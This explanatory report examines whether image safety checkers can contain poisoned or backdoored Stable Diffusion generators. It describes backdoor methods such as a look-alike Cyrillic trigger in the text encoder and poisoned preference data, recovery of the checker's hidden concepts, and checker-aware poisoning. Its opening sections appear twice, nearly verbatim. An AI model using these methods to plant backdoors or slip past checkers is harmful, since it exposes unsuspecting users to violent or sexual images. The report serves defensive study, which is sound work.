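# Can output safety checkers contain a poisoned or backdoored image generator?

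## How a compromised generator and an output checker meet

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Researchers have studied Stable Diffusion most, which Stability AI released to the public in 2022, because anyone can download and change its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour). An attacker can poison a generator by tampering with its weights, or with the pictures and captions it learns from, so that it produces sexual, violent or hateful images from harmless prompts. Many systems also run a safety checker, a separate classifier that inspects each finished image and blocks it if it looks unsafe. These checkers are mostly meant to stop explicit pictures in general, and whether they also stop pictures an attacker has planted depends a good deal on which pictures the attacker picks.

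### One request, from prompt to viewer

Suppose a user types "a photo of a cat" into a service that runs Stable Diffusion. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, write what happens next as a single expression:

image = VAE decoder ( UNet ( starting noise, CLIP(prompt), T → 0 ) )

Stable Diffusion first uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. OpenAI trained CLIP's text and image encoders together so that matching texts and images get similar embeddings. The program then generates random noise, and a denoising network (the UNet) cleans it up over T steps, guided by the text embedding. The result is still a compressed representation, which an image decoder (the VAE decoder) expands into pixels. Later versions keep the same order of stages but change some of the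 parts. Stable Diffusion 3 has several text encoders, and version 3.5 uses a transformer as its denoising network.

The checker runs after the decoder and before the user sees the image. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the source code how the first Stable Diffusion checker operates. It encodes the finished image with CLIP, compares the resulting embedding with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts, and shows the user a black square if the image is too similar to any of them. The comparison doesn't use the prompt. This helps with containment, because a harmful image has to pass the same check however the attacker compromised the generator.

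And attackers can get in at nearly every earlier stage:

- **Training data.** *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes attacks that use doctored pairs of text and image.
- **Personalisation and weight editing.** *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting such tampering, lists two cheaper routes. One misuses the methods by which people teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. The other edits a small number of weights in the layers where the text steers the denoising, and needs no training data at all.
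- **The text encoder.** Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered this one component and left the rest of Stable Diffusion untouched. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) extends attacks of this type to Stable Diffusion 3 and its several encoders.
- **Preference training.** Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned the late stage of training in which developers tune a model on people's choices between two images.
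- **The starting noise.** In *DiffusionHijack* (2026) the attacker tampers with the random-number generator, so that the program begins from noise computed in advance to yield a chosen picture.

### Redirected prompts and hidden triggers

Struppek and colleagues define data poisoning as manipulating a model's training data before or during training. In a targeted attack, the model produces the output the attacker chose for certain inputs and behaves normally otherwise. A backdoor is a special case in which the planted behaviour stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a character or a mark in an image.

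Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on hateful memes captioned "a photo of a cat", and afterwards that prompt produced images resembling the memes. The prompt needs no added trigger, so every user who asks for a photo of a cat sets off the attack.

The text-encoder attack shows how a backdoor works. Struppek and colleagues start from two copies of the clean encoder. They freeze one, the teacher, and train the other, the student, to minimise

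loss = utility loss + β × backdoor loss

The utility loss is small when student and teacher give the same embedding for ordinary prompts, which keeps the tampering inconspicuous. The backdoor loss is small when the student's embedding of a prompt with the trigger matches the teacher's embedding of a different text that the attacker wrote. The weight β balances the two losses, and Struppek and colleagues set it to 0.1. One of their triggers is the Cyrillic letter "o", which looks the same as the Latin one on screen but has a different character code. With that letter in the prompt, a request for boats on a lake returns pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Planting a single backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. Struppek and colleagues mostly used inoffensive targets, but the same training procedure would work for any target text that the image model can draw.

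*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such attacks, expresses these methods in one formula, with an additional term for triggers hidden in the starting noise. It sorts the attacker's possible targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch laid over the image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. The type probably affects how easily a checker can catch the output. A fixed image is easy to block once somebody has identified it, but a small object added to an innocent scene may barely change the embedding of the whole image.

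In practice, the two forms of attack now differ little, because a backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary phrase that people will set off by accident. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its defence against an invisible character and the Cyrillic "o", but also against "beautiful cat", "cool car" and the sentence "I like this photo." Duan and colleagues deliberately chose triggers that occur in normal use, including "traffic accident" and "CEO".

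### The user as victim

Much of the research on unsafe image generation concerns users who word their prompts to get forbidden images. A poisoned generator can instead give such images to users who never asked for them. In the scenario that Wu and colleagues describe, the owner of a service downloads a model from a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, or pays an outside firm to fine-tune one, and puts it online without knowing that it is poisoned. The unwanted images also damage the owner's reputation. The attacker can target a particular community by choosing a prompt that its members are likely to type.

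A user may also submit an odd trigger unknowingly. Struppek and colleagues point out that a malicious tool that offers to improve a user's prompts could insert the Cyrillic letter, and that attackers could post ready-made prompts online for others to copy. But Lin and colleagues also mention that someone who wants offensive images could use a backdoor to get around a safety filter, and in that case the user may well be the attacker.

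A prompt filter is of little use when the user is innocent. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), which tests commercial generators, divides the common defences into input-level ones, such as keyword lists, text classifiers and a language model that reads the prompt, and output-level ones, such as the Stable Diffusion checker, a classifier named Q16 and a multimodal model that judges the picture. The prompt "a photo of a cat" contains nothing for the input-level defences to flag. Struppek and colleagues concede that a scan for non-Latin characters would find the Cyrillic "o", but they expect it to fail against emojis and acronyms, and it would certainly pass "cool car", which uses only Latin letters. Under the attack in *DiffusionHijack*, the prompt has no bearing on the picture. The output checker is therefore the only barrier at the time of the request.

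### How much gets through

Containment means that the generator has produced a harmful image and the checker blocks it before anyone sees it. The number of images that escape is

harmful images shown = triggered requests × emission rate × (1 − share of requests checked × detection rate)

Triggered requests are those that set off the planted behaviour, including ordinary prompts that an attacker has redirected. The emission rate is the share of triggered requests that produce the attacker's image, which studies usually report as the attack success rate. The detection rate is the share of these images that the checker blocks when it runs, and the miss rate is the share it lets through.

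As an illustration with invented figures, take 1,000 triggered requests and an emission rate of 95%, which makes 950 harmful images.

| Share of requests checked | Detection rate | Harmful images shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 95 |
| All | 5% | about 900 |
| Half | 90% | about 520 |

A good checker that covers only half the requests lets through more than five times as many images as it would if it covered all of them.

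Duan and colleagues measured a gap in detection rates close to the one above, between 90% and 5%. They poisoned four models (two versions of Stable Diffusion, each tuned with two training algorithms) to produce blood in response to the trigger "traffic accident", then generated 256 images from them. Three AI judges, by majority vote, found blood in 159 images, an emission rate of 62%. Q16 blocked 149 of the 159, a detection rate of 94%, and let 10 through. The Stable Diffusion checker blocked eight, a detection rate of 5%, and let 151 through. The checkers probably differ so much because they cover different content. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), which uses both classifiers to test generators, describes Q16 as covering violence and hate, while Rando and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion checker's stored concepts are all sexual.

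The formula behind Q16's figure does not account for the images without blood that Q16 also blocked, which were 43 out of 97. In total, it rejected three quarters of everything the models produced. Some of those 43 may have been gruesome in other ways, since every prompt concerned an accident, so they should not all be counted as false positives (harmless images that the checker blocks). Still, an operator (the person or company that runs the generator) would be unlikely to accept that rate across a whole service. Of the 64 images that Q16 let through, 10 contained blood.

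### Why an average detection rate misleads

Developers usually report a checker's accuracy over a test set that mixes several kinds of unsafe image, but an attacker has no reason to use the same mix. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier test of MHSC, a classifier that covers sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. Its overall accuracy was above 90%, but its accuracy on hateful memes was 44.19%. If we treat 44.19% as the detection rate in the illustration above, about 530 of the 950 images get through instead of fewer than 95. The attacker achieves this by changing the subject of the images, without any special technique.

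In checker-aware poisoning, a careful attacker runs candidate images through the expected checker and plants one that passes. This takes little effort when the checker is public, as the Stable Diffusion one is. Duan and colleagues did not do this. Their criteria for choosing what to plant concerned the trigger phrase and what the model could draw, not getting past a filter. Q16's 94% was therefore measured against an attacker who was not trying to evade it, and I would not expect it to hold against one who was.

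## How a compromised generator and an output checker meet

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Researchers often study Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, because anyone can download and change its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour). An attacker can poison a generator by tampering with its weights, or with the pictures and captions used to train it, so that it produces sexual, violent or hateful images from harmless prompts. Many systems also run a safety checker, a separate classifier that inspects each finished image and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Whether the checker blocks the attacker's planted images depends a good deal on which images the attacker chooses.

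### One request, from prompt to viewer

Suppose a user types "a photo of a cat" into a service that runs Stable Diffusion. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, write what happens next as a single expression:

image = VAE decoder ( UNet ( starting noise, CLIP(prompt), T → 0 ) )

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI trained to give matching texts and images similar embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers an encoder uses to represent its input. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into an embedding. The program then generates random starting noise, and a denoising network (the UNet) cleans it up over T steps, guided by the text embedding. The output is still a compressed representation, which an image decoder (the VAE decoder) expands into pixels. Later versions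 keep the same order of stages but change some of the parts. Stable Diffusion 3 has several text encoders, and version 3.5 uses a transformer as its denoising network.

The checker sits between the decoder and the viewer. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the source code how the first Stable Diffusion checker operates. CLIP's image encoder converts the finished image into an embedding, which the program compares with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts. If the image is too similar to any of them, the program blacks it out. The comparison doesn't use the prompt. This helps containment because a harmful image has to pass the same check however the attacker compromised the generator.

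Attackers can compromise an image generator at nearly every stage before its output reaches the checker. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes attacks that add doctored text-image pairs to the training data. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, lists two routes that take fewer resources. One misuses methods for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The other needs no training data and edits a small number of weights in the layers where the text steers the denoising. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, and *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) extends that type of attack to Stable Diffusion 3, which has several encoders. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned the late stage of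 training, when developers tune a model on people's choices between two images. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), the attacker tampers with the random-number generator so that the program starts from noise that will produce a picture chosen in advance.

### Redirected prompts and hidden triggers

Struppek and colleagues define data poisoning as manipulating a model's training data before or during training. In a targeted attack, the model produces the attacker's chosen output for certain inputs and behaves normally otherwise. A backdoor is a special case in which the planted behaviour stays hidden until a trigger, such as a word, a character or a mark in an image, appears in the input.

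Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on hateful memes captioned "a photo of a cat", and afterwards that prompt produced images resembling the memes. The attack doesn't require adding anything to the prompt, so any user who asks for a photo of a cat may set it off.

The text-encoder attack shows how a backdoor works. Struppek and colleagues start from two copies of the clean encoder. They freeze one, the teacher, and train the other, the student, to minimise

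loss = utility loss + β × backdoor loss

The utility loss is small when the student and teacher give the same embedding for ordinary prompts, which keeps the tampering inconspicuous. The backdoor loss is small when the student's embedding of a prompt with the trigger matches the teacher's embedding of a different text written by the attacker. The weight β, set to 0.1, balances the two losses. One trigger is the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different character code. With that letter in the prompt, a request for boats on a lake returns pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Planting a single backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. The experiments used only inoffensive targets, but the same procedure works for any target text the image model can draw.

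*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such attacks, puts these methods into one formula, with an additional term for triggers hidden in the starting noise. It sorts the attacker's possible targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch laid over the image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. The type probably affects how easily a checker can catch the attack. A fixed image is easy to block once it has been identified, but a small object added to an innocent scene may barely change the embedding of the whole image.

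In practice, there is now little difference between redirected prompts and backdoors, because a backdoor's trigger can be an everyday phrase that people will use without knowing it is a trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its defence against an invisible character and the Cyrillic "o", but also against "beautiful cat", "cool car" and the sentence "I like this photo." Duan and colleagues chose phrases because they turn up in normal use, including "traffic accident" and "CEO".

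### The user as victim

Much of the research on unsafe image generation concerns users who craft prompts to get forbidden images, but a poisoned generator can give such images to users who never asked for them. Wu and colleagues describe a service owner who downloads a model from a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, or pays an outside firm to fine-tune one, and puts it online without knowing that it is poisoned. The unwanted images harm the owner's reputation as well as the users. The attacker can even target a particular community by choosing a prompt that its members are likely to type.

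An odd trigger in a prompt does not imply that the user is the attacker either. Struppek and colleagues point out that a malicious prompt tool, such as one that offers to improve a user's wording, could insert the Cyrillic letter, and that attackers could spread ready-made prompts online. But Lin and colleagues mention that someone who wants offensive images could use a backdoor to get around a safety filter, and in that case the user may well be the attacker.

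A prompt filter is of little use when the user is innocent. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), a test of commercial generators, divides the common defences into input-level ones (keyword lists, text classifiers and a language model that reads the prompt) and output-level ones (the Stable Diffusion checker, a classifier named Q16 and a multimodal model that judges the picture). Input-level defences would find nothing wrong with "a photo of a cat". Struppek and colleagues concede that a scan for non-Latin characters could find the Cyrillic "o", but they expect it to fail against emojis and acronyms. It would also let "cool car" through. In the *DiffusionHijack* attack, the prompt has no effect on the picture. Specialised backdoor detectors exist, but a system with only the two common layers has to rely on its output checker.

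### How much gets through

Containment means that the generator has produced a harmful image and the checker blocks it before anyone sees it. The number of images that escape is

harmful images shown = triggered requests × emission rate × (1 − share of requests checked × detection rate)

A triggered request is any request that sets off the planted behaviour, including an ordinary prompt that an attacker has redirected. The emission rate is the share of triggered requests that produce the attacker's image, which studies usually report as the attack success rate. The detection rate is the share of those images that the checker blocks when it runs, and the miss rate is the share it lets through.

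As an illustration with invented figures, take 1,000 triggered requests and an emission rate of 95%, which makes 950 harmful images.

| Share of requests checked | Detection rate | Harmful images shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 95 |
| All | 5% | about 900 |
| Half | 90% | about 520 |

A good checker that covers only half the requests lets through more than five times as many unsafe images as it would if it covered all of them.

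Duan and colleagues measured detection rates close to the hypothetical 90% and 5%. They planted blood behind the trigger "traffic accident" and generated 256 images from four poisoned models (two versions of Stable Diffusion, each tuned with two training algorithms). By the majority vote of three AI judges, 159 images contained blood, an emission rate of 62%. Q16 blocked 149 of the 159 (94%) and let 10 through, while the Stable Diffusion checker blocked eight (5%) and let 151 through. The rates probably differ because the checkers cover different content. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), which uses both classifiers to test generators, describes Q16 as covering violence and hate, while Rando and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion checker's stored concepts are all sexual.

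The formula for Q16's figure doesn't count the images without blood that the checker also blocked, which were 43 of 97. Overall, Q16 blocked three quarters of the images the models produced. Every prompt concerned an accident, so some of those 43 may have been gruesome in other ways, and they should not all be counted as false positives (harmless images that the checker blocks). Still, an operator (the person or company that runs the generator) would hardly accept that rate of blocking across a whole service. Of the 64 images that passed, 10 contained blood, or nearly one in six.

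### Why an average detection rate misleads

Developers often report a checker's accuracy over a test set that mixes several kinds of unsafe image, but an attacker has no reason to use the same mix. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier test of MHSC, a classifier that covers sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. Its overall accuracy was above 90%, but its accuracy on hateful memes was 44.19%. If the detection rate in the illustration above is 44.19%, about 530 of the 950 images get through instead of 95. The attacker needs no special technique for this, because changing the subject of the images is enough.

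A careful attacker would go further and plant only an image that had already passed the expected checker, which is called checker-aware poisoning. This takes little effort when the checker is public, as Stable Diffusion's is. Duan and colleagues did not do this; their criteria for choosing what to plant concerned only the trigger phrase and what the model could draw. Q16 therefore scored 94% against an attacker who was not trying to evade it, and there is little reason to expect the same figure against one who was.

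### Other layers, and what the checker needs

Defence in depth means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful images independently, 1% get past both, but if both layers miss the same images, 10% still get through. Against a poisoned generator, a prompt filter misses almost everything, so combining it with an output checker gives roughly the same protection as the checker alone.

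Further layers of defense have to come earlier, in training. Rando and colleagues argue that curating the training set is "likely much more effective" than any output filter. That is good advice for a developer who controls the data, but an operator who downloads finished weights has no data to curate. Curation helps against an attack on the text encoder because, as Struppek and colleagues note, a backdoor cannot produce a concept that the image model never learned to generate. It helps much less against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, because the attacker supplies new training images.

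Duan and colleagues tried auditing the preference data before training. When they set six statistical detectors to flag 1% of clean image pairs, each found fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs. When the detectors were set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the best found 23.8%. Human annotators flagged 0.83%. They also found that clean preference training gradually weakens poison from an earlier fine-tuning stage, which lowers the emission rate in the formula, but this does not help when the preference data itself is poisoned.

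So a great deal rests on the checker, and it contains an attack only under four conditions:

1. It has a category for the content. Besides blood, Duan and colleagues planted targets that no checker could sensibly list, such as baldness for "CEO", and neither filter reduced any of these by more than 2.73 percentage points. The authors point out that this need not be an error, since no single picture is unsafe. The harm lies in the pattern over many requests, which a checker that judges one image at a time cannot measure.
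2. It recognises the content in the images that this attacker chose. MHSC had a category for hateful images and still did badly on the memes.
3. It does not fail together with the generator, as it might if the two share an encoder (a common-cause failure).
4. It is running. The operator decides this, and without a checker all 950 images in the illustration reach a viewer.

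## The Stable Diffusion safety checker and what it looks for

A safety checker can contain an attack only if it has a category for what the attacker planted. Outsiders know the exact categories in the checker that came with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. They are 20 short phrases, each stored as an embedding with its own threshold. Seventeen describe content to block, and three "special care" phrases make the checker stricter when an image matches them. Rando and colleagues found that the developers added the checker to the code only three days before the public release.

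### How the checker decides

The checker uses cosine similarity to measure how alike two embeddings are. For embeddings a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, multiply the first number in a by the first number in b, the second by the second and so on, then add up the products. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. (The function in the code has the name "cosine_distance", but it returns the similarity, so a higher value means a closer match.)

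The 20 stored embeddings come from CLIP's text encoder, and a picture of a naked person should have an embedding fairly close to that of the word "nude". For each finished image, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the image through CLIP's image encoder, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. It compares this embedding with the three special care embeddings. If any similarity is above that concept's threshold, a number called the adjustment rises from 0 to 0.01.
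3. It compares the image with each of the 17 blocked concepts and computes a score for each.
4. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, it replaces the image with a black one.

The score for a concept is

score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

The checker's code works this way in Diffusers, a library by Hugging Face (2023) that many people use to run image generators. Rando and colleagues give pseudocode for the same steps in their appendix, but they swap the two adjustment values, using 0.01 for images that match no special care concept. In their main text, as in the code, a match makes the checker stricter.

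Here is an invented example with embeddings of three numbers instead of 768. An image of a family on a beach has the embedding (2, 10, 3). The embedding of "nude" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "young child" is (0, 0, 1). The length of the image's embedding is √(4 + 100 + 9) = 10.63, so its similarity to "nude" is 2 / 10.63 = 0.188 and its similarity to "young child" is 3 / 10.63 = 0.282. The thresholds below are real.

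| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "young child" (special care) | 0.282 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.062 |
| "nude" (blocked) | 0.188 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The score for "young child" is above zero, which raises the adjustment to 0.01. This pushes the score for "nude" above zero, and the program blacks out the family's photograph. Without the match on "young child", the score for "nude" would have been −0.002 and the image would have passed.

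The margins are also this small in the real checker, where all 20 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. The developers explain in a code comment that raising the starting value of the adjustment makes the filter stronger but may block more harmless images. Boykis (2022) called this tuning very manual and a matter of human judgement. The adjustment shifts all 17 thresholds together and cannot add a new category.

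### What the 17 concepts are

The developers published the embeddings without the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases with a dictionary attack. They ran candidate words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for embeddings identical to the stored ones. The candidates included the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of obscenities, names of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. A run took about a minute on one graphics processor. When no single word matched, they tried phrases that combined the closest words.

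This gave them 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly, including "nude", "porn", "nsfw" and "explicit content", and close guesses for the other two. After releasing the paper, they learned that the plain-text list was in an online repository of LAION, the organisation whose image collection Stable Diffusion was trained on. The list confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases.

All 17 concepts are sexual. The three special care concepts are "young girl", "young child" and "little girl". Nothing on the list concerns violence or gore. Rando and colleagues generated violent pictures that the checker did not stop, including pictures of violence against children. The special care concepts don't affect such pictures because they only tighten the rules on sexual content.

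The checker therefore has no rule against the images that a generator poisoned toward gore would produce. A better image encoder or more careful thresholds would not change this, because the checker would still be measuring how close a picture of a wound is to words like "nude". The few images of blood that it blocked in Duan and colleagues' tests must have scored above the threshold for some sexual concept, because nothing else can cause a block. Raising the adjustment would eventually block more gore, but it would probably also block a great many harmless pictures.

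If a generator is poisoned to produce sexual images, the checker is at least designed to detect them. But Rando and colleagues got sexual images past it with little effort, so it is unreliable even in the categories it covers.

### Harmless images that it blocks

Rando and colleagues found some false positives without searching for them systematically. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The blocked images matched the concept "nsfw", and some also matched "uncensored" and "18+". Some abstract images with no recognisable subject matched both "nude" and a special care concept.

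Fifteen images of one person are too few to estimate a general false positive rate, but they do show that the checker relies on whatever associations CLIP learned in training. CLIP apparently associates this politician with adult content. A sudden rise in blocked images is therefore a poor sign that a generator has been poisoned, since it could just mean that a certain politician is in the news.

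### How its verdicts compare with people's

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that is the most useful source for a detection rate on a larger set of images. Participants looked for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful images, which is close to what an innocent user of a poisoned generator experiences. They typed prompts into a website, saw up to 12 images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted the harmful ones. Five trained raters judged each of about 1,500 submissions, and an image counted as safe if at least three called it safe.

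Quaye and colleagues then ran the images through the Stable Diffusion checker and a set of seven proprietary classifiers. The set flagged an image if any one classifier put the probability of harm above 50%. The table gives shares of all the images.

| | Unsafe and flagged | Unsafe but missed | Safe but flagged | Safe and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 28.2% | 42.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
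| Seven proprietary classifiers | 60.6% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 25.7% |

The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 40% of the images that the raters considered unsafe and about 4% of those they considered safe. The proprietary set flagged 86% of the unsafe images and about 13% of the safe ones.

Quaye and colleagues point out that the Stable Diffusion checker mainly covers sexual content and will likely miss other kinds of harm, but it also missed many sexually explicit images. At least three raters marked 769 of the images, about half of the total, as sexually explicit, while the checker flagged only about 430 images as unsafe for any reason. Even if all of those were sexually explicit, the checker missed at least 44% of the images in that category.

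The proprietary classifiers' detection rates also depended on the subject of the image. They flagged 99.5% of the sexual images but only 59% of the violent ones, so even against a much better checker, an attacker who can choose between the two would get more images through by choosing violent ones.

The sample is unusual, though. The generators had some safety filtering of their own, so some of what participants saw had already got past other filters, which may make the Stable Diffusion checker look worse than it is. One participant supplied more than a third of the submissions. The generators also hadn't been poisoned, so the images were whatever participants could get them to produce, whereas an attacker could select images that the checker is known to pass.

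*DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) gives another set of figures, taken from an earlier study by Qu and colleagues. On a mixed set of images, the checker had a recall of 0.52, a precision of 0.59 and an accuracy of 0.75. This means it detected about half of the unsafe images, and about four in ten of the images it blocked were harmless.

The three numbers together imply that only about 30% of the test images were unsafe, so a checker that passed every image would have scored about 70%, close to the reported accuracy of 75%. They also imply that the checker wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless images, against 4% in *Adversarial Nibbler*. The rates probably differ because the tests contained different harmless images, and an operator can't assume that either rate will hold for a real service.

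The same checker therefore has three measured detection rates, 52%, 40% and the 5% that Duan and colleagues found on images of blood. The rates probably differ mostly because the tests used different mixes of subjects. To find out how well the checker would contain a particular attack, an operator has to test it on that attack's images.

El Khader and colleagues propose their own filter, which scores much higher, with a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.92. But it checks only the prompt, partly because processing a short text takes less computation than processing an image. Its scores therefore don't show that it could contain a poisoned generator.

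### Why the developers hid the list

Rando and colleagues sent their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to those who had integrated the model into Hugging Face's software. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues consider this reason valid but think the drawbacks outweigh it, because people who build on the model cannot judge what the checker covers or what they need to add.

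For poisoning, the auditors' case against hiding the phrases is stronger. Hiding them barely hinders an attacker, who can recover them in a minute with a dictionary attack and can test images on the public checker without knowing them. It hinders an honest operator more, because the operator doesn't learn that violent content needs a second classifier.

The documentation has hardly improved since. In June 2026, the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, one of the research groups that created Stable Diffusion, still had no list of concepts. Its entries for training data and evaluation contained only the words "More information needed". According to the card, the model can identify "NSFW" (not safe for work) images, which an operator could easily take to include gore.

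### Curating the training data instead

At the end of their paper, Rando and colleagues recommend curating the training set, but they did not test this experimentally. The value of curation against an attacker who controls part of the training depends on where in the process the attacker intervenes.

If the attacker only plants images in a public collection, a developer can remove the harmful ones by screening the collection before training. Millions of images are too many to check by hand, so the developer has to use a classifier. A classifier with the same 17 concepts as the output checker would leave the gore in, and the generator would then learn to draw images that the checker cannot recognise. Curation adds protection in this case only if the developer screens for more than the checker covers.

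When an attacker fine-tunes the finished model, as Wu and colleagues did, an output checker becomes preferable to curating the training data. The checker may be weak, but it inspects the images the model generates after the attack, whereas curation happens before the attack begins.

This holds only if the operator gets the checker from a source the attacker does not control. Diffusers bundles a generator's parts into a pipeline, and Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation for the Stable Diffusion pipeline, lists the checker as a component alongside the text encoder and the image decoder. Someone who publishes a poisoned pipeline could therefore include a checker with altered thresholds. An operator who downloads a pipeline from a stranger would do better to load the checker separately from CompVis.

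### The checker since 2022

The checker's coverage does not appear to have changed. Its concept embeddings and thresholds are in the weights file, so adding a concept for violence would require new weights as well as a small code change. In early 2025, the file history on a branch of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* showed that only the model card and a copy of the weights in another format had been added after the original weights. The code Boykis quoted in November 2022 also matches Hugging Face's later version.

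The original Stable Diffusion pipeline still uses the safety checker. Hugging Face's documentation listed the checker as a required component by default in July 2025, and in May 2026 it listed the same default for Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant with its own version of the checker class. The older models also remain easy to get. In July 2026, CompVis was still hosting a 2022 model on its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* page, with instructions for running it in Diffusers.

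Some later versions of Stable Diffusion come without the safety checker. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the Diffusers pipeline for SDXL, a larger successor from 2023, does not include the checker, and explains how to add it. Users asked about version 2.1 in another thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* The checker can be added to these versions because it needs only the finished image, regardless of which model generated it. El Khader and colleagues may have added it to SDXL, since they show violent and sexual images that SDXL produced with the checker switched on.

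People probably use this checker today mainly with first-generation Stable Diffusion models and fine-tuned versions of them. It is unclear whether any generator first released in 2025 or 2026 ships with it.

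## Newer image classifiers and services that combine several checks

The Stable Diffusion checker has no concept for violence or hate, so an operator who wants to block such images needs another classifier. Some classifiers detect exposed body parts, and others apply a small trained model to CLIP embeddings. The most recent are vision-language models (language models that also accept pictures), which compare an image with a written policy. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on building checks into the generator, points out that common image classifiers have different target labels, so an operator who cares about gore has to test each one on gore.

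### Body-part detectors

NudeNet is an open-source tool with a detector that finds explicit areas in a picture and a classifier that labels the picture as a whole. The detector returns a label and a confidence score for each body part it finds. The operator chooses which labels count as unsafe and sets the confidence threshold. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6. *AEGIS* (2026) treats nine labels as unsafe, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies as well as genitals, breasts and buttocks, so a checker using its list would block many holiday photographs.

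A shorter list would reduce false positives but wouldn't widen coverage. NudeNet detects nudity, so it would miss a picture of a stabbing in which everyone is dressed.

### Classifiers built on CLIP

Q16 and MHSC start the same way as the Stable Diffusion checker, by running the finished image through CLIP's image encoder. Q16 then compares the embedding with just two text embeddings, one for acceptable images and one for unacceptable ones, and picks the closer:

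unsafe if similarity(image, negative prompt) > similarity(image, positive prompt)

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain in *UnsafeBench* how Q16's developers produced the two embeddings. The developers started with sentences like "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", then adjusted the numbers in the sentences' embeddings until they best separated 2,941 images that people had rated as morally good or bad. The images illustrate harm, inequality, degradation and deception, among other things. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to any phrase, so nobody can recover a list of concepts from them as Rando and colleagues did for the Stable Diffusion checker. Qu and colleagues therefore had to infer Q16's coverage from its training data. They concluded that it covers violence, hate and shocking images but not sexual ones.

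MHSC feeds the CLIP embedding to five small classifiers, or heads, one for each of its categories. Each head can return a score between 0 and 1. The developers, several of whom also worked on *UnsafeBench*, trained it on 800 labelled images from text-to-image models. That is a very small training set for five categories, but the images are of the kind MHSC is meant to check.

### Models that apply a written policy

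LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2 are vision-language models adapted for moderation. *KidsNanny* (2026) tested versions with about 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. A model of this type can take a policy along with the image, and changing the policy can change the verdict. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) demonstrates this with its own model, SafeGuard-VL. Under a policy that allows sexual content, SafeGuard-VL passes a sexual image but still blocks other kinds of unsafe images.

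A model doesn't necessarily follow the policy in its prompt. Qu and colleagues trained their own vision-language model, PerspectiveVision, to follow it by using each unsafe image in two training examples. The correct answer was "unsafe" when the policy listed the category the image violates among other categories, and "safe" when it listed only categories the image doesn't violate. A model that ignored the policy would get one of the two wrong.

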